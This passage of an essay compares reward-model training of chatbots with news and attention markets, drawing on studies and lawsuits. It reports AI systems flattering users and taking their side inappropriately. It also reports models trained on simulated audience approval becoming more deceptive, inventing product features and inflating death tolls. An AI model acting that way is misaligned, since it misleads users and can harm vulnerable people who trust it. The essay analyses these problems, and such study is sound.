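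To find that rate, the developer would have to run an A/B test for months and count the remaining users. The test would show which policy loses more users, but not which answers drove them away, because each user might have read hundreds. A newspaper also struggles to tell which article lost it a subscriber. Editors and developers can both read complaints and guess, but the guess can affect a reward model only if somebody turns it into a score.

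### One score for many tastes

The thousand readers in that example all behave alike, but raters often disagree, and a standard reward model combines their choices without any information about who made them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income.

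They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks customers which answers they prefer, including answers that mention the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of the customers are well off and find the information slightly annoying, while the other 20% badly need it. If the annoyance has a value of −1 and the benefit a value of +10 (figures invented for the arithmetic), mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points to the average student (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores it about 1.4 points below the answer that doesn't. This happens because the comparisons record which answer each customer prefers but not how much it matters to them.

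Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a reward model ranks more than two answers by how often each beats the others on average. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that economists have studied closely.

Suppose someone asks whether to leave a secure job and open a café. One answer is enthusiastic, a balanced one weighs the risks, and a negative one flatly says no. Sixty per cent of raters rank the enthusiastic answer first, the balanced one second and the negative one last. The other 40% rank the balanced answer first, the negative one second and the enthusiastic one last.

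| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Flat refusal | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The reward model ranks the balanced answer first, although most raters prefer the enthusiastic one. Xing's hurried raters produced a similar reversal because they overlooked some differences, but these raters notice them all and still disagree. The result also depends on which poor answers the developer includes. If the developer left out the refusal, the enthusiastic answer would rank first.

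Clicks and comparisons combine people's tastes differently. An angry column that 30% of people click and the other 70% can't stand will earn more than a sober one that 20% click, because those who dislike it scroll past. If raters compared the two columns, the same 70% would vote against the angry one. Averaging over raters therefore gives some protection against material that does well in attention markets by exciting a minority, even though it repels everyone else.

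Minorities whose strong preferences are justified lose out, like the students who need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can't always tell from comparisons alone which answer has the highest average value, however many they collect. They can in some cases, such as when raters' disagreements amount to similar random noise around every answer. But giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Those who like the enthusiastic answer best could help it by ranking the balanced one last.

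Developers can create the same problem by mixing comparisons made under different instructions. In one set of comparisons published by Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in another they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to these sets and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted to the helpfulness set scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for the model fitted to the harmlessness set and 25% for the model fitted to both.

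To address this, they have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or were following different instructions. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer in only 13% of cases, but it was about two percentage points less accurate at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions. In the Pell Grant case, scoring answers this way might do more harm, because it would penalize any answer that some raters disliked.

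### A newspaper for the middle

Newspapers face a similar choice about whose taste to serve. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) presents a mathematical model in which readers like news that agrees with their beliefs and newspapers can slant a story by leaving facts out. Each newspaper reports a weighted average of the facts and the belief it aims at. A newspaper without rivals aims at the middle of its readers' beliefs, provided they aren't too far apart. An owner with two newspapers would aim them at different groups but stay within the range of readers' beliefs, whereas competing owners might aim beyond it.

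A standard reward model resembles the single newspaper in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, because it uses one score for everybody. A newspaper that serves the middle will still slant towards a mistaken belief that all its readers share. Similarly, averaging over raters can cancel opposing tastes, but it preserves any taste that most raters share.

A preference for answers that agree with the user could be one of these shared tastes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in three public collections of human comparisons. They rated how much each answer agreed with the user using an AI grader, which matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points.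 The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries.

Agreement is often the right response, so these gaps overstate any taste for flattery. The collections differed most when agreement was wrong. When users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The preference that remains after averaging therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and how the developer questions them.

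### When the model knows who is asking

Many chatbots now place notes about the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new question. The developer may have trained the policy on one averaged score, but its answer depends on all the text it receives, including those notes. Because the notes differ between users, a single policy can cater to separate audiences, much like the owner with two newspapers.

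Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much a profile of the user affects a model's sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, designed to draw agreement, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model accepted a claim that it should have corrected or questioned.

A profile of the right person raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. The effect shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about mathematics and science came between the profile and the message.

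Matching the user is only part of the explanation, though. Without any profile, long conversations with one of the invented people raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when the message came from a different person. Personal conversation may make models more agreeable in general.

Because the experiment used invented people and tempting messages, it tests how sensitive models are but doesn't show how often real users get such answers. It also didn't train the 14 models, so it can't show which part of their earlier training made them responsive to profiles. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, training on approval taught a model to treat gullible users differently. In this experiment, giving already trained models an extra paragraph was enough to change their answers.

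Personal information can also fix the problem in the Pell Grant example. If the reward model and the policy both know a student's family income, the policy can learn to mention the grant to the students who need it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest filtering profiles, summarising them differently or leaving them out when the user may need correcting. A developer could leave out a parent's suspicion of vaccines when the parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, because that suspicion, unlike family income in the student aid example, doesn't change which answer is correct.

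## Does it matter that no rival outlets compete within a training run?

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, two newspapers may print more extreme news when rivals own them than when they share an owner. Readers' tastes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from rivalry. A training run has one policy and no rival outlets, so it might escape the worst of what attention markets produce if rivalry is the cause. But it would also lack any restraint that rivals place on each other. Economic theory supports both views of rivalry.

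### Competing for a recommendation

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse a game between two or more creators. Each makes one item and chooses how much quality and how much "gaming" to put into it. Gaming means any trick that raises engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as a sensational title. In one version of the game,

engagement = quality + gaming

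benefit to the user = baseline + quality − gaming / tolerance

cost to the creator = quality + γ × gaming, where γ is less than 1.

Gaming is therefore the cheaper way to raise engagement. The platform excludes any item whose benefit is below zero, because the user would ignore it, and recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all creators pay their costs.

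Suppose the baseline and the tolerance are both 1 and γ is 0.1. An item made with no effort gives the user a benefit of 1 and has an engagement of 0. Adding one unit of gaming costs the creator 0.1 and raises engagement to 1, but reduces the user's benefit to 0. Any more gaming would drive the user away unless the creator also added quality. A rival who wants 1.5 units of gaming has to add 0.5 units of quality, and the two together cost 0.65 and raise engagement to 2.

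This is why quality and gaming rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users are all alike and gaming costs something, an item with more gaming has at least as much quality as one with less. They looked for the same pattern in Milli and colleagues' survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using the author's anger to measure gaming and the number of likes to measure quality. Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them.

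Users gain little from the extra quality. With two creators and the numbers above, the recommended item contains about 0.52 units of quality on average, but the user's average benefit is about 0.003 because gaming cancels nearly all of it. If the platform recommended items at random, neither creator would have a reason to make an effort, and every user would get the baseline benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that users who are all alike are worse off than under random recommendation whenever the baseline is positive. When users differ in their tolerance for gaming, they can be better or worse off.

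Making gaming harder can even reduce quality. If γ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the average quality of the recommended item falls from 0.52 to 0.14, because creators have to spend more on gaming to keep up with each other and have less left for quality.

A lone creator in this game would add neither gaming nor quality, because the platform would recommend the item anyway. This holds only because the prize for being recommended is fixed. If a creator earned more for every extra unit of engagement, as a site does when it shows more adverts to people who stay longer, gaming would be profitable even without a rival.

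### Rivals who expose errors

*Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), gives reasons to expect rivals to improve the news. It describes a market with diligent outlets, which always find a story if there is one, and careless outlets, which find it only if they pay to look. Readers can't tell which kind they are reading. When a careless outlet has no rival and prints nothing, readers don't know whether it missed a story or there was none, so the outlet can save its money. If a diligent rival prints the story, readers can see that the careless outlet missed it.

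Gentzkow and Shapiro's historical example is the Crédit Mobilier scandal of the 1870s, in which congressmen, most of them Republicans, had taken bribes. Republican newspapers at first dismissed the story as slander, while Democratic and independent ones gave it more space and reported more of the key facts. Eventually the Republican papers reported as many of the facts as the Democratic ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro presume that the Republican editors realised some readers would learn the truth elsewhere.

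Outlets can expose each other in this way without competing for the same readers. The *Boston Globe* and the *Los Angeles Times* sell in different cities but cover many of the same national stories, so readers of either newspaper can use the other to judge what their own missed.

Exposure by rivals works only if an outlet values its reputation and its readers want accuracy. People who follow a partisan commentator for entertainment may not mind when a rival points out what the commentator left out. Mullainathan and Shleifer similarly conclude that when all readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper, but they all still slant their stories towards that belief.

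One experiment gives limited support to the more hopeful view. According to CGO's *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media*, Zeeshan Samad and Lucas Rentschler found that competition may make articles more accurate when media firms have no bias of their own. Outlets with a cause to promote may respond differently.

### Rivals who take attention away

Competition can also weaken an outlet's reason to do good work. *Competition for Attention and News Quality* (Chen and Suen, 2023) offers a model of why the number of news outlets has grown while their quality has declined. In the model, new outlets make the news industry as a whole more informative, so readers pay less attention to each existing outlet. Those outlets then gain less from improving their work. As their quality falls, readers give them even less attention, which lowers quality further. When paying attention becomes easier for readers,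 the market has room for more outlets, but quality still falls.

This conflicts less with Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument than it seems to, because a rival can both reveal that a newspaper missed a story and leave that newspaper with fewer readers to pay for reporters. Which effect is larger depends on the market. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) found that newspapers facing new competition for readers and advertising provided less content, particularly local news.

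*Can Media Pluralism Be Harmful to News Quality?* (Innocenti, 2021) adds that competition between two sources with opposite biases can reduce the quality of information when readers have limited attention. Someone who read both a Republican and a Democratic newspaper could have pieced together the facts about Crédit Mobilier, but someone with time for only one would have depended on that newspaper's account.

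### What a lone writer would still do

A producer with no rivals can't be exposed by a second source covering the same events, or lose readers to a better outlet. The decline in Chen and Suen's model can't happen either, because it requires new outlets to enter the market.

Even without rival outlets, a writer competes with everything else a reader could be doing. Teasing headlines and leaving out details can attract clicks even when the reader's only alternative is to close the page. The freelancers in Serra-Garcia's study used both tactics, though they had little direct competition. None of them saw another writer's summaries, and readers could ask for more about as many studies as they liked, so a click for one writer didn't rule out a click for another.

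The sharing group, whose tips depended on being among the most shared, competed more directly than the click group and left out slightly more of the accurate information. This suggests that a reward for attention is enough to cause the loss of information, and that competition may add to it. But sharing differs from clicking in other ways, so the result doesn't show that competition caused the difference between the groups.

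### One policy and its own samples

Some training methods look like a contest. In group-relative methods, the best known of which is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the policy writes several answers to the same question. A reward model or another scorer gives each answer a score, and the training program calculates

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

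The program then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about afternoon coffee, and they score 1, 2, 2 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 1.9, 2, 2 and 2.1 would give the same advantages. A tiny lead can therefore count as much as a clear one, even if the tiny lead comes from random error in the reward model.

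The advantages in a group add up to zero, so one answer can do well only if another does badly. But the same policy wrote all four answers and will now write more like the winner, so a losing answer doesn't correspond to a newspaper that closes. The policy also writes each answer without seeing the others, so it can't respond to a rival answer the way a newspaper responds to a rival's front page. And several answers in a group can have a positive advantage, whereas only one creator earns anything in the recommendation game.

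Training programs subtract the group mean for a reason that Gentzkow and Shapiro also give for comparing newspapers. On a quiet day every newspaper is thin, so a reader can tell little from one thin front page about how hard the reporters worked, and can tell more by comparing it with another newspaper's. Similarly, a hard question can lower the score of every answer. Subtracting the mean removes the effect of the question and makes training less noisy, and the answer with the highest score still gets the most encouragement. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes how much influence each question has.

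A policy is therefore much like a lone creator paid for every unit of engagement. If compliments raise the score, the policy gains from adding them whether or not it has a competitor. In the recommendation game, creators had to add quality along with gaming because users would otherwise leave. No users leave during training, so the policy faces the same constraint only if the reward model gives low scores to answers that users would reject. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it doesn't depend on whether a user would stay.

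The other answers in the group don't expose errors as a rival newspaper might. Suppose all four answers claim that caffeine leaves the body within an hour. The false claim affects all their scores alike, so subtracting the mean removes any penalty for it. If one answer gets the time right, a person reading all four would at least notice the disagreement, but a reward model that scores each answer separately may not detect it. A developer can restore some of this check by using a judge that compares the answers side by side and giving it a reliable source.

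### Playing against itself

Self-play preference training is closer to a real game. A judge compares two answers rather than scoring each separately, and an answer's reward is the probability that it beats one from the current policy or an earlier copy of it. The reward therefore depends on the answer it is compared with. The aim is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

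This can change which answer wins. In the earlier example of someone thinking of opening a café, most raters preferred the enthusiastic answer, but the standard reward model put the balanced one first because everyone preferred it to the refusal. In self-play, the policy would soon stop writing refusals, so the balanced answer would no longer gain wins against them. The policy would then settle on the enthusiastic answer, which beats both of the others.

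If most raters preferred answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, any single answer the policy settled on would lose to one of the others, so the equilibrium would be a mixture of the three. A reward model that gives each answer one score can't represent these circular preferences.

Even here, the policy competes against copies of itself, and the developer chooses the judge. No audience can go elsewhere, and the opponent is rewarded for showing that an answer is false only if the judge takes that into account.

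### Training to win customers and votes

Companies reintroduce rivalry when they use language models to compete with each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They use "Moloch's bargain" to mean gaining competitive success while losing alignment, which here means becoming more deceptive or harmful.

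Each task used 1,024 real texts in training and another 1,024 in testing. The texts were descriptions of electronic products on Amazon, biographies of political candidates, or news articles. During training, the model wrote two messages about each text. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

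El and Zou then had the simulated audience choose between messages from the trained and untrained models. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the original texts. The table shows the results for text feedback. "Deceptive" means product misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Comparisons won by the trained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
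|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, though in sales the increases were only a few tenths of a percentage point. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract's sales and election figures combine gains and harms from different models or training methods, so they don't describe any single trained model.

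The models also encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often on social media, and their campaign statements became more populist. Under text feedback, the share of populist statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. El and Zou count populism as misalignment but acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public feeling. A populist statement isn't necessarily false, so a rise in populism is weaker evidence of harm than a rise in invented facts.

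In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80. The models had instructions to be truthful, but the simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the original text, so it could not catch such inventions. The training formulas also had no KL penalty and no separate reward for accuracy. A developer could add both and show the audience the original text.

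### Was it the competition?

The audience was simulated, which limits what the results show about real customers and voters. El and Zou partly tested whether the results carry over by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama model's description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This supports the claim that training made the sales pitches more appealing. It doesn't show whether training on the reactions of real people, who may know something about the product, would lead to as much deception.

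El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by facts such as age, sex and income instead of biographies. The trained models again won more comparisons, and misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections again rose. But averaged over both models and both training methods, disinformation in elections didn't change and harmful encouragement fell slightly, so the harms evidently depend on who judges the messages.

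The two messages in each training comparison came from the same model, although El and Zou describe their results as an effect of competition. No other company's model adapted to it, took its customers or produced a message noting that the watch case might not be silicone. The trained model competed only in the tests, against its own earlier version. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on an audience's approval, and a company with no competitors could train a model the same way.

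Competition matters before training begins, because it gives companies a reason to train models this way. El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, but their experiment didn't include several companies responding to each other, as a race would require. Real competitors might make the problem worse by matching each other's exaggerations, or reduce it by exposing them.

Companies that supply models can also restrict this kind of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign messages through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the job because of its election content. They found no comparable restriction on training models for sales or social media engagement.

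### Competing for votes on a leaderboard

AI developers compete more directly for approval on Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Xing examined. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how the site hides the names of the two models a visitor compares and uses the votes to rank models publicly. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a model just because they like the company, but developers can still fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

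Visitors vote after reading, so a model can't win just by promising a good answer. But nobody tells them to check facts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that they often favour answers that agree with a claim, even when the claim is unjustified. Training a model to win these votes would reward it for agreeing when it should not.

Developers could also move up the ranking without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Ten identical models would get slightly different scores by chance, so a developer that publishes only the best score can rank higher through luck.

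*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. In the paper's tests on the real site, submitting several private versions raised scores even when the models were identical or nearly so.

If the versions really differ, the developer also learns from private testing which one visitors prefer. Choosing that version optimises for approval without further training, and the developer can use the results in the next training run. Rivalry can then shape what the policy learns even though no rival takes part in the run.

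These findings describe the site's practices up to April 2025, and its rules may have changed since. Xing and Bhattacharjee and colleagues were still using its votes in 2026 to study people's preferences, but their results don't show how much developers now tune their models for the ranking.

### Rival chatbots with opposite biases

Competition between developers could also help users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user may get the full benefit of a perfectly aligned model from several misaligned ones if some weighted average of the developers' interests is close to the user's own.

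One of its examples is a doctor who consults chatbots supplied by drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 5. Each company gains 3 when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 3 when the doctor prescribes the other. Drug A's maker then values the two drugs at 9 and 2, and drug B's maker values them at 3 and 8. The averages are 6 and 5, the same as the patient's values. The two companies' biases cancel out, which allows competition to serve the doctor.

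*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many developers and users with different goals. If developers can commit to different rules of conversation for different users, and a similar condition holds, every user gets the benefits of a fully aligned model. Personal information made chatbots more sycophantic in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, but in this setting it helps users because developers compete to serve each of them.

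Both results are mathematical and depend on biases that offset each other. If both drug companies also profited from keeping the doctor in conversation, every weighted average of their interests would include that incentive. The same applies if all developers fit their reward models to raters who like agreement.

Users can compare answers from several chatbots themselves, as some readers in the 1870s compared newspapers. But Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that more newspapers add little if they all reprint the same wire stories. Similarly, a doctor who consults five chatbots is unlikely to catch a mistake that all five picked up from the same text.

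## Do reputation and liability restrain a developer more than an outlet?

A doctor who notices a chatbot's mistake may stop trusting it, and a patient harmed by the mistake may sue. Newspapers face both risks too, but Serra-Garcia's freelancers faced neither, so their summaries may be less informative than what an established outlet would print. A company that sells a chatbot under its own name also has a reputation to lose, though how much this restrains the company depends on which faults its users can detect.

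### Seeming accurate

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro show how an outlet that wants to seem accurate can become less accurate. The readers in their model want the truth, unlike those in Mullainathan and Shleifer's, who like news that agrees with them. But they can't check most stories, so they judge an outlet's accuracy partly by whether its reports match what they already believe.

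In a hypothetical example, a reliable outlet is always right and a careless one is right 80% of the time. Readers think a new outlet is equally likely to be either. They also correctly believe there is a 70% chance that afternoon coffee harms sleep. A reliable outlet prints "harmful" 70% of the time, while a careless outlet that prints what it finds does so 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Readers who see "harmful" raise their estimate that the outlet is reliable from 50% to 53%, and readers who see "harmless" lower it to 44%.

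Now suppose the careless outlet's own reporting points to "harmless". This has a 63% chance of being correct, but the outlet will look more reliable if it prints "harmful", as readers expect. Readers who understand this will give it less credit for printing "harmful", so the outlet slants only until both reports do equally well for its reputation. Here that happens when it prints "harmful" in place of about one in five of its "harmless" stories. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, and readers can no longer judge its reliability by which story it prints.

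The result changes if readers later learn the truth. A reliable outlet never makes mistakes, so a single exposed error shows that an outlet is careless. With these numbers, honest reporting is better for the outlet if readers learn the truth more than about 38% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that slant should be weaker where readers get independent evidence.

Chatbot users get such evidence on some questions and hardly ever on others. A programmer runs the code and soon sees whether it works. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out. If the model carries over, a developer concerned about its reputation has good reason to make the chatbot write working code, but may also have a reason to let it agree with the person who stopped speaking to their sister.

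Slant could be a worse problem for chatbots than for newspapers, because a chatbot can suit its slant to each user and its errors are less exposed. Thousands of people see a newspaper's error, and some of them will know better and complain. A chatbot's error is usually seen only by the user who asked, who is less likely to notice it because they didn't already know the answer.

The policy itself has no reputation to protect, but the same inference can affect its training through the raters. A rater who can't check two answers has some reason to think the one matching their own beliefs is more likely to be correct. Even a rater trying to reward accuracy will then sometimes reward agreement, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

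### Trusting a chatbot that takes your side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people think better of a chatbot that agrees with them. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

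Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two models, only one of which affirmed what they had done. They then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Difference with the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +1.03 |
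| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

Participants who received more flattering advice became surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, and they rated the model that gave it higher on every measure. In letters to the other person in a dispute, 75% of participants who had received the less flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the more flattering advice.

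Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". They may have taken agreement as a sign of accuracy, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation. A simpler explanation is that they enjoyed hearing they were right and judged the models generously for it. The experiments can't tell which is correct, but either effect would improve a sycophantic chatbot's reputation.

General distrust of AI did not make people less susceptible to its influence. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response about a dispute came from a person and others that the same response came from an AI. Participants rated the response lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much.

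Participants rated the chatbot right after the conversation, before they could have learned how the other person would react. In the reputation model, this situation rewards slant most. Somebody who lost a friend after following the advice might rate the chatbot differently a month later. Participants also said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. The experiments compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore don't show how a chatbot would fare if it took no side and simply explained how the other person might see things.

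### What users notice

Sycophancy can damage a developer's reputation only if users recognise it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people recognise it. They used 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025 and about 140,000 comments, all from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT.

Users could easily spot compliments at the start of an answer, and many found them irritating, but catching ChatGPT agreeing with a bad idea took more work. One user with a startup deliberately proposed weak business plans and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, or compared ChatGPT's answer with a rival chatbot's.

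A chatbot user can run that second test in a minute, but a newspaper reader can't ask for the same article written for somebody with the opposite opinion. Still, people have little reason to test an answer they like, and some learned too late that they had been flattered. One user lost all motivation for a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive ones. The figures are rough because they come from a program that counted words from a list of emotional terms. Some of the people who valued ChatGPT's affirmation were dealing with trauma or isolation, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

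Some users who disliked it moved to another chatbot. Others stayed and wrote instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them, a subject that came up in about 8% of the discussions, or learned to skip the compliments. OpenAI loses customers only when users leave, so the other responses put much less pressure on it. The forum also can't show how many people never notice, since they would have nothing to post about.

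A developer that responds to these complaints will probably cut the compliments first, because users can see them. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, after its flattery became a public embarrassment. A model that stopped complimenting users but still took their side in every quarrel would attract much less attention.

### Newspapers, platforms and products

The law can penalise a company even when its customers are content. For newspapers, the best-known legal risk is defamation, publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the Supreme Court limited that risk in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) by requiring public officials who sue to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

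Defamation law protects the people a newspaper writes about, but not a reader misinformed by an article about insomnia. Readers have trouble suing even when bad information physically harms them. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a case from 1988 in which two people ate wild mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because it feared that liability would discourage people from writing about anything risky.

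European law has protected newspapers in a similar way. The Austrian paper *Krone* advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction and sued. In 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice held that the incorrect advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

Social media platforms have had even stronger protection in the United States. Under Section 230, part of a 1996 law, courts can't treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Chatbot developers may not have this protection, because their own models write the answers, but the question is unsettled. Developers can also face defamation claims. OpenAI won an early case in 2025, brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The Georgia court held that, given OpenAI's warnings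 about errors, a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact.

Most of the serious cases against chatbot developers rest on negligence and product liability. To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, even if no one was careless. In both kinds of case, the plaintiff can challenge the decisions behind an answer, such as what the developer rewarded in training and which tests it ran before release. Readers can hardly ever sue a newspaper over an editor's decision to pay writers by the click.

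FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that if developers are liable for advice that turns out badly, they will stop their chatbots from giving useful information about things like cleaning chemicals or a bad tooth. Liability would then favour empty answers, as attention markets do, but for a different reason. A developer is much less likely to be sued over a needless refusal than over a dangerous answer.

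### Where the cases stand

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent case in October 2024 against Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, its founders, and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's chatbots. The company argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and allowed most of the case to continue, treating the app as a product for the claims about its design. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* describes the decision as a sign that courts were willing to examine AI companies' liability.

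The defendants settled the case and four others in January 2026, before any jury heard it, on terms that were not immediately available, according to Duffy (2026) in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. As a result, no appeals court reviewed the judge's early ruling. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company went bankrupt in October 2026 after several lawsuits and serious revenue problems, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

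Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still open.

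At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with about a dozen similar cases against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous because, among other things, it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In effect, they treat extreme sycophancy as a design defect. The cases are moving slowly, and in August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

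Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Three private suits followed two days later, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The complaint in that case describes ChatGPT as designed to maximise engagement (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026), an allegation no court has tested.

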